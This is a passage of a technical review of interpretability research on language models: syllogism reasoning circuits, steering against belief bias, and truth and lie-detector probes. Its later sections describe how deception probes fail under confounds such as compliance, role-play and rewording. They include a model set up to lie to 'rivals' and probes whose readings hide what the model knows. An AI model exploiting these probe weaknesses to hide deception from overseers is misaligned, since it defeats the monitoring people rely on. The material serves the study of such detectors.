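### Beliefs in a syllogism circuit

The last token reveals little about how the model got to its answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, instead tried to find the components that draw the inference. They used GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019 with 345 million parameters, and had it complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right continuation is C. The tempting wrong one is the middle term B, because the text has already said that all A are B. The measure of success was

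δ = logit(C) − logit(B),

where a logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

To find the components involved, the researchers changed a term in the prompt, for example by replacing the second B with another letter. They then restored the original activations one component at a time and measured how much δ recovered. They describe a mechanism with four stages.

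1. Some attention heads in early layers repeat the first premise, which favours B.
2. Others detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the remaining term, C, to the end of the text.

The model therefore corrects a tendency to repeat itself, which is quite different from applying a rule of logic.

A circuit is necessary if disabling it harms performance, and sufficient if it maintains performance when all the other heads are disabled. The researchers disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output. For arguments with letters, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. For arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", it was still necessary, and it recovered most of the model's performance on its own. For arguments with false premises, such as "All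 pilots are people. All people are blond", it was necessary but not sufficient, so something outside the circuit also affected the result.

Kim and colleagues propose that additional heads bring in beliefs from training. They tested this by replacing only the subject, A, which should not affect the choice between B and C. On average, δ did not change when the arguments used letters but fell by 0.66 when they used real words, although this effect varied greatly between arguments (standard deviation 1.27).

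The meaning of the subject therefore influences the inference, but it is less certain that this influence is belief. "Mortal" may be a more likely word after "men" than after the replacement, regardless of what the model represents as true, in which case the extra heads would be carrying word associations. The main experiments also do not identify these heads individually. Their existence is inferred from the circuit's failure to work alone.

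Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B showed a pattern compatible with the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, while small Qwen2.5 models suppressed the middle term at a different position. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 100% of arguments with letters, 81% of arguments with true premises and 70% of arguments with false premises. Pythia 410M did better with false premises (51%) than with true ones (40%), so false premises do not always make the task harder.

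Because the task was to complete valid arguments, it can show why a model fails to reach an implausible conclusion that follows, but not the other half of belief bias, why a model accepts a plausible conclusion that doesn't follow. The circuit was also not a general mechanism for logic. It was both necessary and sufficient for only five of the 15 forms that are valid without existential import, including the only four on which GPT-2 Medium reached 60% accuracy.

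### Removing the plausibility task

If validity and plausibility overlap in a model's activations, separating them might reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried this with a vector for the difference between the two tasks,

μ_V−P = μ_V − μ_P,

where μ_V is the mean activation over all the validity items and μ_P is the mean over all the plausibility items. Adding it during a judgement of validity should move the model's activations away from those it has when judging plausibility. The vector worked poorly at its original length, so the researchers multiplied it by 1.5.

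In Qwen2.5-32B, the intervention lowered CE from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. This accuracy is the average over the four combinations of validity and plausibility, so accuracy on congruent items is half of CE above it and accuracy on conflict items is half of CE below it.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Congruent items (%) | Conflict items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answers** | 99.0 | 64.2 |
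| **Direct answers with the vector** | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| **After reasoning** | 99.3 | 89.9 |

The vector corrected many errors on conflict items but introduced nearly as many on congruent ones, so the model became less biased without becoming much better at logic. Reasoning improved its answers to conflict items without making its answers to the other items worse.

The vector's success is still surprising, because the researchers add the same vector to every item, so it contains no information about which conclusions are plausible. If it had only made the model more or less willing to say "valid", the model would have had to give nearly the same answer every time to reduce CE to 0.07. Its average accuracy would then have been about 54%, based on the signal detection estimates for this model. The vector must therefore have changed how later layers used the content of each argument. It is unclear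 what changed, because the two tasks differ in more than the property to judge. For example, the validity prompts are longer, and only they contain premises.

For Qwen3-14B the paper reports a much better result, with CE falling from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70%. But 96.70% is also the accuracy that the paper's main table gives for this model after reasoning, and it is exactly the average of the four accuracies in that table. The match could be a coincidence, but an accidental copy is at least as likely, so the number is weak evidence that a single vector can replace reasoning.

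The choice of layer may also have made the results look better than they are. The researchers tried five multipliers on the two main models and picked, for each model, the layer that most reduced CE while lowering accuracy by at most 5%. They describe only a training set and a test set. If they compared the layers on the test set, the reported scores are the best of many attempts and would probably be worse on new arguments.

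### Conditional steering

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their steering vector from the model's successes and failures. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms from a database of word meanings, ran each model on 2,400 of them, and subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. They then added this vector, Δφ, to the model's activations φ with a strength α:

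φ′ = φ + α Δφ.

They applied it about three quarters of the way through the network, where linear probes detected both validity and plausibility best. The table shows results for prompts without solved examples. "Fixed" means that every argument received the same vector, at the best strength the researchers found.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed | 58.17 → 73.56 | 44.04 → 6.35 |
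| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | 78.27 → 85.10 | 30.77 → 14.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed | 85.00 → 83.27 | 8.46 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed | 77.79 → 77.79 | 17.50 → 17.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, conditional | 77.79 → 92.60 | 17.50 → 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, conditional | 85.29 → 85.28 | 7.12 → 5.19 |

Their content effect resembles the SemEval score, so it also rises when a model favours one answer regardless of content. A negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α on invalid ones, so the vector largely controls how often the model answers "valid". For a model that gives one answer too often, a fixed push towards the other will raise accuracy and lower the content effect even if belief bias stays the same.

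A fixed push could not help Llama 3.2 3B, so Valentino and colleagues let the sign of α depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, stores the activations of the training arguments along with their correct labels. For a new argument, it finds the stored activations most similar to the new argument's and pushes the model towards the label most of them have, "valid" or "invalid".

The classifier's vote is already a judgement of validity, and with a strong enough push the model's answer repeats it. The rise from 77.79% to 92.60% is therefore better evidence of what a classifier can extract from the model's activations than of a bias being removed from its reasoning. The classifier can recognise validity from Llama 3.2 3B's activations much more accurately than the model's own answers suggest. This supports the idea that the model represents validity to some extent separately from its final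 verdict. However, the training and test arguments come from the same generated dataset, so the classifier may partly be recognising logical forms that were in its training data.

Outside that dataset, the fixed vectors had mixed effects. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction with several premises, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen2.5 7B from 53.6% to 56.4%, but Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. On Rulebreakers, which tests whether models detect when formal logic and factual acceptability diverge, two of the three models got worse and the third did not change. A vector that corrects a preference for one answer on syllogisms can easily worsen performance on another task.

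### Training on form and removing content

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples. In 2024, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi reduced content effects by fine-tuning on syllogisms with invented words, where plausibility cannot help the model find the right answer. Valentino and colleagues point out that the bias did not disappear. Li and colleagues similarly trained a SemEval system on abstract placeholders, and it showed no clear bias.

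These successes are compatible with the conjecture that models confuse validity with truth because their training data contains too few valid arguments with false premises. They do not confirm it, because training on pure form could reduce the bias whatever its cause. A more direct test would vary the proportion of such arguments in the training data and measure both CE and the cosine between the two directions. If the conjecture is right, both should fall as the proportion rises. If the cosine mainly reflects a shared verdict, it should stay about the same even when the bias disappears.

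Another approach keeps content out of the judgement altogether. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each syllogism with the letters A, B and C. A simple program then looked up whether the form was valid. On the English test set, this method was 100% accurate, compared with 98.43% when the model judged the arguments itself. The competition's measure of content effect fell from 2.13 to 0. But an unbiased system with 98.43% accuracy would score about 2 on that measure by chance, so the improvement is not evidence that the model had a belief bias.

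The rewriting step still depends on a language model to identify which phrases refer to the same class. In the multilingual part of the competition, the program treated singular and plural forms such as the Italian *rosa* and *rose* as different terms unless the model first expressed the argument's structure in English. Muhamad and colleagues also found that irrelevant premises could cause the model to rewrite an invalid argument as a valid one, which the program then classified as valid.

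## What a truth probe can be said to measure

Researchers name a probe after the labels on its training data, so they call it a truth probe if it learns from true and false statements and sorts new ones correctly. But if another property, such as being widely believed, divides all those statements in the same way, the probe's accuracy does not show which property it detects. The same problem arises with a validity probe when most of the valid arguments in its training data have plausible conclusions.

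### Building a truth probe

To build a truth probe, researchers usually run labelled statements through a model and record the activations x at one layer. They record them at the last word or the punctuation mark after it, because the model hasn't processed the whole statement before then. The probe's score is θ · x, and the main methods differ in how they choose the direction θ.

The difference of means sets θ = μ_true − μ_false. Logistic regression instead treats

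p = σ(θ · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

as the probability that a statement is true. With y = 1 for true statements and y = 0 for false ones, it adjusts θ and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Marks and Tegmark point out a drawback of logistic regression. If a model represents a statement's topic along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt θ to cancel the effect of the topic. This sorts the statements better, but θ no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means does not have this problem, as long as topics are spread evenly over true and false statements.

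In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

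### Evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tried all three methods on the LLaMA-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words with all three methods. Probes that detected only some quirk in the sentences about numbers would be unlikely to classify statements about Spanish words this well.

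They also steered the models and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that a model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic regression direction trained on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate.

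Marks and Tegmark tested whether such probes only detect likely text. They assembled 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable, and trained probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes were good at separating true from false statements about Spanish words, where true statements tend to be more likely, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less likely. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond likelihood.

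The 13-billion-parameter model complicates this conclusion, because its difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 when the researchers used it to steer judgements of truth. This may be because they tested steering on the statements about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. Marks and Tegmark also accept that uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed or verifiable.

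### Rival properties

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this limitation is hard to remove. People can only label statements whose truth they can settle. For those statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and verifiable", "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still get an excellent score.

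A truth probe may learn a property that only coincides with truth in its training data. Image recognition has a similar, well-known problem. If every training picture of a cow shows grass and every picture of a camel shows sand, a classifier may learn to recognise the ground. The remedy is to add pictures of cows on sand. But nobody can label a statement "true" if no one can verify it, so some properties other than truth will always fit the probe's training labels.

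Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt an earlier truth probe for the model LLaMA 30B. The probe classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly but only 37–41% of their negations, so it must have learned something that was only correlated with truth in its training data.

CCS avoids the need for labels but not the objection. For any property B, the probability that a statement is true and has B, plus the probability that it is false or lacks B, equals 1:

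Pr(x ∧ B) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬B) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the consistency condition as well as a probe for truth. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, CCS probes met their training conditions almost perfectly but were only 50–57% accurate. Most had learned which statement in each pair contained the negation.

Even a probe that tracks truth may not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he would never act on them. A representation counts as a model's belief only if the model also uses it, which steering can test.

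*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds that the labels reflect what people know, not what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never learned where Bissau is may have no internal judgement for the label to match. A two-way probe must still classify the statement as true or false, and must do the same for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", whose place names are invented. In 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a signal for "neither" distinct from those for true and false.

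### Aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* turns the objection about rival properties into an exact argument:

1. A training method receives activations and labels, but not the name of the property that the labels stand for.
2. Suppose properties A and B have the same label on every training example.
3. Training a probe for A and training one for B are then the same calculation, with the same result.
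4. If A and B also share their labels in the test set, the probe is equally accurate for both.
5. Neither the training nor the test is therefore a reason to call it a probe for A rather than for B.

The paper calls this perfect aliasing. The conclusion is about the evidence, not the probe, which may follow A, B or a mixture of the two.

The most informative test examples are those on which A and B have opposite labels. Let s₁ be the probe's score for a random example that has A, and s₀ its score for a random example that lacks A. Then

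AUROC_A = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

If everything that has A lacks B, and the reverse, the two groups swap places for B:

AUROC_B = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁) = 1 − AUROC_A.

A probe with an AUROC near 0 for truth is therefore a nearly perfect probe for the opposite label.

The paper demonstrates this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the person asking for it is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. In trials with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials could be detecting either.

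In a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that always gave rivals the false answer, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Another probe, trained on trials with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations. The activations still contained the information about the bit, although a reader could easily conclude from the first probe's score that the model had lost or hidden it.

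The comparison has three weaknesses. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples (700 instead of 350), so the extra data may account for some of its advantage. The paper does not report how well that probe did on new ally trials. And since the prompt states the bit, the probe may have found a stored copy of the prompt rather than something the model had worked out.

In one variant, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, which partly addresses the last concern. The second kind of probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the probe was not simply reading a word from the prompt. But the model played this variant less reliably, and the ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374.

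A probe can succeed despite aliasing. Two probes for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ally trials under different system prompts, both classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same set of rival trials, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the second had 0.986. The first behaved like a detector of the prescribed answer and the second like a detector of the truth, a difference that could not be seen in their results on ally trials.

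### A probe for validity

The same argument applies to validity and plausibility, which have identical labels on congruent items and opposite labels on conflict items. Suppose a training set has 500 valid and 500 invalid arguments, and 90% of each group are congruent. A classifier that responds only to the conclusion's plausibility gets 900 of the 1,000 right. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of one that detects validity but makes random errors on 10% of items.

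| Classifier detects | Items like the training data | Congruent items | Conflict items | Equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only plausibility** | 90 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **Validity, with 10% errors** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Researchers cannot tell the two classifiers apart using a test set with the same proportions as the training set. Measuring AUROC does not help, since the plausibility classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 on such a set. Researchers have to report results on conflict items separately.

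The aliasing is only partial here, because validity and plausibility have different labels on 100 of the training arguments. A probe could use these to learn about validity, but the difference of means will still mix the two properties. Suppose validity adds a vector v to a model's activations and a plausible conclusion adds a vector p. If a share q of the arguments are congruent, then

θ = μ_valid − μ_invalid = v + (2q − 1)p.

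With q = 0.9, this gives θ = v + 0.8p. When v and p are perpendicular, the average score of the valid conflict items minus that of the invalid ones is

θ · (v − p) = |v|² − 0.8|p|².

This is negative if p is more than about 12% longer than v. The "validity probe" would then tend to score invalid arguments with plausible conclusions above valid arguments with implausible ones.

Overlap between v and p makes conflict items even harder. If the vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.6, similar to the one Bertolazzi and colleagues measured between their two directions, the gap between valid and invalid arguments is 2.88|v|² on congruent items but only 0.08|v|² on conflict items. Even a little noise would hide the gap on conflict items.

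Logistic regression can learn from the conflict items to give plausibility less weight. But in this training set, arguments with plausible conclusions are nine times as likely to be valid as invalid. Unless the model represents validity very clearly, a probe that ignored plausibility would be less accurate on the training data, so logistic regression will still give plausibility some weight.

### Likelihood, persona and compliance

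von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for aliasing in eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, one of them in two versions. They wrote three test sets in which the true answer always conflicts with a property that may accompany truth in the training data.

- **Likelihood.** The prompt describes a game that rewards false answers and includes many examples of them. The model then gives a false answer to the next question, such as whether 11 is prime, a higher probability than the true one.
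- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows answers that disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives each probe's AUROC for true answers in Llama 3.3 70B.

| The probe's training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
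|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
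| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe scored below chance on at least one test, usually the compliance test. Truth and compliance have opposite labels on that test, so the AUROC of 0.105 for true statements in chat form is also an AUROC of 0.895 for compliance. Compliance therefore affected the probe's score more than truth did, though truth may still have had some effect. Likelihood was a smaller problem and had almost no effect on the probe trained on plain statements, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found.

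The researchers also collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as a normal assistant and some in a role such as a flat-earther. When each answer kept its original prompt, the prompt alone was enough to tell whether the answer was true, and most of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both kinds of answer followed the role's prompt, but scored 0.991 when both followed the assistant's prompt. Moving answers to a different prompt therefore cannot by itself explain the drop.

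Such confounds limit what probes can show about a model's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that telling a model to play a historical figure changed its answers but had little effect on how a truth probe scored the figure's false beliefs. This suggests that the model does not adopt those beliefs. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, which could stay the same even if the model's beliefs changed.

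### Changes of wording

A probe can also fail because the model separates true from false statements less clearly when their form is unusual. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a fall in AUROC could not come simply from training on one kind of text and testing on another.

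They measured how unusual a text was to a model by its perplexity,

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where N is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the i-th token. Perplexity is high when the likelihood per token is low. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 for simple statements in their original form, but it fell as perplexity rose. The other model families showed the same trend, though it was very weak in Gemma 3 4B. Translation lowered AUROC sharply even though it barely changed perplexity. On a set of exam questions, AUROC fell about as steeply when the researchers kept only those that the model answered correctly.

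These alterations are harsher than ordinary rewording. Heavy typos can remove information the model needs, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Still, a probe is probably less accurate on untidy text than on tidy textbook sentences. If unusual wording also weakened a model's representation of validity but not its representation of plausibility, v would become shorter relative to p, and a validity probe would depend more on plausibility.

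### Better training data

Many of these failures come from a probe's training data, so different data should fix them. The new probe that passed all three tests supports this. von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple statements and their negations, together with questions whose prompts require the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest, so the true answer is neither the one the prompt requires nor the more likely one.

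Adding these questions to the statements in chat form raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. This is not surprising, since the researchers designed the questions to remove that confound. The role-play results are better evidence because the training data contained no such roles. When true and false answers both followed a role's prompt, the AUROC for Llama rose from 0.885 to 0.975. Haller and colleagues similarly found that negation did no harm once a probe had been trained on negated statements, so the earlier failures on negation came from the probes, not the models' representations.

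Passing tests for known confounds does not rule out unknown ones. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 when both kinds of answer followed a role's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe had an average AUROC of at least 0.900 for role-play in all three models, but in Gemma 3 27B it fell to 0.693 for one role, a wizard from the Harry Potter world. The researchers expect that further confounds remain.

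Better data are easier to produce for validity than for truth. Researchers can check whether a short argument is valid regardless of whether anyone believes its conclusion, so they can include all four combinations of validity and plausibility in equal numbers. Then q = 0.5, the term (2q − 1)p disappears, and the difference of means no longer includes plausibility. They would still have to balance the likelihood of the conclusions and include prompts that demand the wrong verdict. They would also need to test the probe on logical forms absent from its training data, because it might have learned to recognise particular forms rather than validity in general.

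## Whether truth probes track what follows from the premises

A truth probe trained on simple facts could help check arguments if its score for a conclusion depended on the premises before it. Premises do change the scores of such probes. But even a probe that perfectly measured how likely a conclusion is, given the premises, would not show whether the argument is valid.

### Conditional truth and validity

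Suppose a probe reads the probability that a model gives to a conclusion, first on its own (p₀) and then after the premises (p₁). Suppose also that the model accepts the premises with probability t and otherwise falls back on its earlier belief. If the argument is valid, accepting the premises makes the conclusion certain, so

p₁ = t + (1 − t)p₀.

If the argument is invalid and its premises are irrelevant to the conclusion, then p₁ = p₀. The table shows what the probe would read with t = 0.9 and invented values for p₀.

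| Conclusion | p₀ | p₁ | Change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whales are animals (valid)** | 0.95 | 0.995 | +0.045 | +2.3 |
| **Whales can walk (valid)** | 0.02 | 0.90 | +0.88 | +6.1 |
| **Roses are flowers (invalid)** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mice are insects (invalid)** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| **It rained (invalid)** | 0.20 | 0.71 | +0.51 | +2.3 |

The level p₁ does not separate valid from invalid arguments. "Whales can walk" scores 0.90 after premises that entail it, while "roses are flowers" stays at 0.95 after premises that do not support it. Any threshold low enough to accept the valid argument about whales therefore also accepts the invalid one about roses.

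The change from p₀ to p₁ does not separate them either. "Whales are animals" rises by only 0.045 because the model already believed it. The argument about rain has the premises that the street is wet if it rained, and that the street is wet. It is invalid, because something else could have wet the street, but its premises are still good evidence of rain. If the street is wet after 10% of dry nights, Bayes' theorem gives

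p₁ = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71.

The invalid argument therefore raises the probability of its conclusion eleven times as much as the valid argument that whales are animals.

Changing the scale does not solve the problem. A logistic regression probe computes the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as a score and then converts it into a probability. Log-odds spread out values close to 1, but they change by nearly the same amount for the argument about rain as for the argument that whales are animals. Dividing the change in probability by the largest possible rise, 1 − p₀, gives 0.9 for both valid arguments and 0 for roses and mice, but it gives 0.64 for rain, and stronger evidence would bring an invalid argument closer to 0.9. This ratio is also very sensitive to noise when people already believe the conclusion. With p₀ = 0.95, an error of 0.03 in p₁ changes the ratio by 0.6.

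No rescaling can work in general, because validity does not depend on any particular set of beliefs. An argument with premises Q and conclusion C is valid if

P(C | Q) = 1

for every probability distribution P in which Q has a probability above zero. A probe can at best read one such distribution, the model's own. In that distribution, roses are almost certainly flowers whatever the premises say. To show that the argument is invalid, one has to consider a distribution in which roses might be a kind of moss.

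### What a probe would read in each case

The next table compares properties that a probe's score for the conclusion might track. "Expected answer" means the answer the prompt requires from the model.

| Property tracked | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth in the world** | High | Low | High | Low |
| **Truth given the premises** | High | High | High | Low |
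| **Validity** | High | High | Low | Low |
| **Expected answer to "Is the conclusion true?"** | High | Low | High | Low |
| **Expected answer to "Does it follow?"** | High | High | Low | Low |
| **Expected answer to "Does it follow?", with instructions to answer wrongly** | Low | Low | High | High |

The two congruent combinations, in the outer columns, do not separate truth in the world, truth given the premises, and validity. Valid arguments with implausible conclusions test whether a probe responds to the premises at all. Invalid arguments with plausible conclusions test whether a conclusion must follow from the premises to score high. No combination separates validity from the expected answer to "Does it follow?", so a researcher also has to change the question or the instructions.

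A probe for truth given the premises can easily look like a partly successful validity probe. If it accepts every conclusion with a reading above 0.5, it judges three of the four kinds of argument correctly, and its AUROC for validity with the invented values for whales, roses and mice is also 0.75. Its content effect score is

CE = ½[(1 − 1) + (1 − 0)] = 0.5,

about the same as that of the students whom Evans and colleagues tested. The probe's mistakes also match the misinterpreted necessity account of human reasoning, in which people fall back on belief when the premises settle nothing.

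### Changing the premises

The most direct evidence on how premises affect truth probes comes from Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They trained probes at each layer of Llama 2 7B and 13B, and of OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone, as with an ordinary truth probe, and others on hypotheses that followed relevant premises.

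One dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions. For example, one question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there. These premises support the hypothesis that the answer is December and contradict the hypothesis that it is June.

Schouten and colleagues then changed the premises in four ways. They called the premises incorrect instead of correct, replaced them with unrelated statements, replaced their letters with random ones, or removed them. The table shows the average readings of two logistic regression probes for Llama 2 7B, each at its most accurate layer.

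| | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported answer, premises called correct** | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| **Supported answer, premises called incorrect** | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| **No premises (all answers)** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Contradicted answer, premises called incorrect** | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| **Contradicted answer, premises called correct** | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Relevant premises moved the probes' readings in the right direction, even for the probe trained without premises. A probe that tracked only real-world truth would have given the same reading with and without the premises.

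The researchers also measured unwanted changes, in multiples of the premise effect

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h),

where p(h) is the reading for the hypothesis alone and p(h; q⁺) is the reading after premises called correct. Two of the error scores are

E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE| and E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|,

where q̃ stands for scrambled premises and q′ for unrelated ones. Neither should affect the truth of the hypothesis, so both scores should be 0. For the probe trained without premises, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90, so a line of random letters typically moved the reading as far as a relevant premise did. Training with premises lowered the scores to 0.52 and 0.58.

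These scores can exaggerate the problem because they are large when the premise effect is small. The premise effect should be small when the model already believes the conclusion, as it is for "whales are animals." The scores also ignore the direction of the effect. Random letters may push readings up for some hypotheses and down for others, while relevant premises mostly push them the right way.

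Two more error scores, E3 and E4, concern premises called incorrect. E3 is above zero if these premises still move the reading the same way as premises called correct. E4 is above zero if calling the premises incorrect makes any difference. A model that takes statements in the text at face value should have an E3 of 0, and a model that relies on its own estimate of whether the premises are true should have an E4 of 0. The two scores cannot both be 0. For example, if the reading is 0.50 without premises, 0.80 after premises called correct and 0.60 after premises called incorrect, E3 is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 and E4 is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

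In the later layers of OLMo, instruction tuning shifted the balance towards E4 errors. Schouten and colleagues suggest that a tuned model is more likely to represent earlier statements as true, even those it would otherwise represent as false. This would correspond to a higher t in the formula for p₁.

The second dataset, SNLI, pairs a description of a picture with another statement about it, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The readings of the probe trained without premises hardly depended on whether the prompt called the description correct or incorrect. For supported statements, the average reading was 0.67 when the prompt called it correct and 0.71 when the prompt called it incorrect. The probe may have responded to the shared topic of the two sentences. SNLI is also a weak test because one can often predict the label from the statement's wording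 alone.

The researchers found that in every layer of Llama 2 7B where a probe did better than chance, the probe was also sensitive to the premises. This does not mean that the model draws inferences in all of those layers, because the researchers measured sensitivity as the average size of the premises' effect, regardless of its direction.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

Schouten and colleagues also changed the model's representation of the premises without changing the text. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations for premises described as correct towards "false" along each probe's direction. When they then applied the same probe to the hypothesis, its readings fell by at most about 10 percentage points for supported answers and rose for contradicted ones.

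This result is evidence that the probe tracks truth given the premises rather than validity. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true, so a validity probe's output should not change when the model comes to represent a premise as less true, whereas the output of a probe for truth given the premises should change, because t falls.

The opposite movements also count against a simpler explanation, that a false sentence raises the probability a model gives to other false sentences, whether or not they follow from it. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), models may learn to represent truth because true sentences tend to appear near other true sentences, and false ones near false ones. The paper found that in Llama 3 8B, intervening on the truth representation tended to raise the probability of the correct answer after misleading false sentences.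 But if the falsity of the premises were the only influence in the experiment by Schouten and colleagues, readings for supported and contradicted answers should both have fallen.

The experiment lacks half of the comparison needed, because the supported answers in EntailmentBank are also true, which leaves no valid arguments with implausible conclusions. A true answer after unrelated premises resembles an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion, but E2 measures only how far the probe's reading moved, not whether it fell, as it should if the probe tracks validity. All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so larger current models may behave differently.

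### The answer expected of the model

A probe's reading can also change because the context requires a different answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B as it processed "yes" or "no" after questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of the real answer. After this instruction, the probe separated true and false answers less well. After two examples of reversed answers, it scored false answers higher than true ones.

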